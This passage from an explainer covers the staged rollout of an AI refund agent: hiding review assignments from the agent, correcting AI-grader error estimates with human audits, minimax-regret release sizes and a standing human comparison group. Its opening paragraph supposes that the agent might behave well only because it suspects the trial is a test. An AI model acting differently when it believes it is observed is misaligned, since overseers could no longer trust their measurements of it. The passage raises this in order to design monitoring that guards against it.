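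The retailer should therefore keep the assignment out of anything the agent can read while it works. The simplest way is to reveal the random draw only after the agent has committed to a decision. The system then either carries out the refund or sends it to an employee, and the agent sees the same prompt, tools and order record either way. An agent that works in several steps might still notice that nobody is approving its actions. Hiding individual assignments also won't help if the agent behaves well throughout the trial because it suspects the whole trial is a test. The retailer would discover that only by continuing to grade random cases after the rollout.

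### Grading after the rollout

Employees can't grade 80,000 requests a month. An AI grader can, but its mistakes would bias the error rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses a small number of human audits to correct the AI's verdicts on a large number of cases:

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N + \bigl(\bar Y_n - \bar f_n\bigr).$$

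Here $\bar f_N$ is the share of cases the AI marked as errors among the *N* that only it graded. Among the *n* cases that both people and the AI graded, $\bar Y_n$ is the share people marked as errors and $\bar f_n$ is the share the AI marked as errors. The difference between these last two shares is used to correct $\bar f_N$.

Suppose people audit a random 1,000 requests and find 20 errors, while the AI flags 38 of the same requests. The AI's rate on the audited cases is then 3.8% instead of 2%, which is 1.8 points too high. If the AI also flags 3.6% of the other 79,000 requests, the corrected estimate of their error rate is 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8%.

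The method needs no assumptions about how the AI grader works. A poor grader widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate. For rare errors, though, even a fairly good grader can make this formula less precise than ignoring the AI altogether. Suppose the grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions. At a true error rate of 2%, it disagrees with people on

$$0.98 \times 2\% + 0.02 \times 20\% \approx 2.4\%$$

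of cases, which is more than the number of errors. With the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the margin is about ±0.96 points. The 1,000 human verdicts alone would give ±0.87.

A later version, which Merad and colleagues include in their software library, fixes this by giving the AI's verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\bigr).$$

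It starts from the error rate that human graders found in the audited cases, then adds λ times the difference between the AI's flag rate on the unaudited cases and its flag rate on the audited ones. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value here is about 0.44, so the estimate is 2.0 + 0.44 × (3.6 − 3.8), or 1.9%. The margin falls to ±0.70 points, which would take about 1,500 human grades to reach without the AI.

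Merad and colleagues found a gain of similar size on a public set of 568 conversations that experts had marked as safe or risky. The AI grader estimated that about 65% were risky, compared with about 52% according to the experts. Combining 100 expert labels with the AI grader's verdicts gave an estimate as precise as one from 143 to 157 expert labels alone.

The AI may grade small refunds more accurately than larger ones. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that correcting each stratum separately can help a good deal when accuracy differs in this way. The retailer would correct the results for A and B separately, then combine them using the earlier weights of 62.5% and 37.5%. As a rule of thumb, Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human labels in each stratum. That seems too few for a refund agent,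 because 50 requests at a 2% error rate contain only one error on average.

The audited cases have to be a random sample of the same requests the AI is grading. Merad and colleagues say that practitioners break this rule more often than any other assumption, typically by using labels they collected earlier. If the retailer corrected January's verdicts with October's audits, the correction would not account for the AI's errors on gifts without receipts. The method also treats the human verdict as the truth, so the estimate misses any error that people overlook.

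### Widening in steps

The retailer should change one thing at a time and write down a forecast before each change. It could start by raising the unsupervised share of A from 2% to 20%. It would still forecast an error rate of 1.2%, but it has to allow for chance variation in both months when it compares the results. If graders check 1,000 of the new cases, the two measured rates could easily differ by 0.95 percentage points even if the agent hasn't changed. A result of 2.0% would therefore be inconclusive, and the retailer should grade more cases before going further.

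Next, the retailer could take the least risky part of C, such as undisputed refunds between $100 and $200. Suppose there are 8,000 of these a month. One way to choose how many to release is the minimax-regret rule, which Manski uses for decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the one the retailer would have made if it had known the error rate. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

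Say that reviewing one of these requests costs $6 and catches every error, and that an uncaught error costs $120. If the agent were always wrong, each released request would cost $114 more than reviewing it. If it were always right, each review would waste $6. Releasing a share *s* balances the two when

$$114\,s = 6\,(1-s),$$

which gives *s* = 5%, or 400 requests. The answer depends heavily on what the retailer is willing to assume. If it were certain that the error rate couldn't exceed 9%, the same rule would release 56%. Since the 9% is a guess, 5% is the more sensible start.

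Under the earlier assumption that C's rate is between one and three times B's, the forecast for 400 cases is 12 to 36 errors. If graders find 48, a rate of 12%, the assumption has probably failed, and these refunds should go back to full review while somebody finds out why. If they find 20, the rate is 5%, with a margin of about 2.1 points. There is then no direct evidence for only the remaining 12,000 requests a month, and the worst-case range for the error rate across all traffic shrinks from 1.5–21.5% to 1.9–13.9%. The retailer can then release more refunds in this band and begin sampling the next one. It shouldn't assume that the agent will handle disputed requests equally well, because none have been in a slice yet.

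Once the agent handles nearly all of A and B, the retailer should permanently leave a random 2% of those requests, about 1,600 a month, to employees who don't see the agent's proposals. Without this group, it is hard to tell why errors have increased. Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 1.9% to 3.0%. If the employees' rate has also risen, from 1.0% to 2.1%, the requests have probably become harder. If the employees' rate is still 1.0%, the likely cause is the agent or the way customers have learned to use it. Grading a month's 1,600 cases measures the employees' rate to within about half a percentage point, which is usually enough to tell these two explanations apart.

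At $3 a request, the comparison group costs about $4,800 a month. If the retailer also wants to know whether the agent drives people away over a year or more, it should assign whole customers to the group rather than single requests. The group's roughly 53 requests a day also keep a few employees in practice, but the retailer would need far more staff if an automatic stop sent all 2,700 daily requests back to people.
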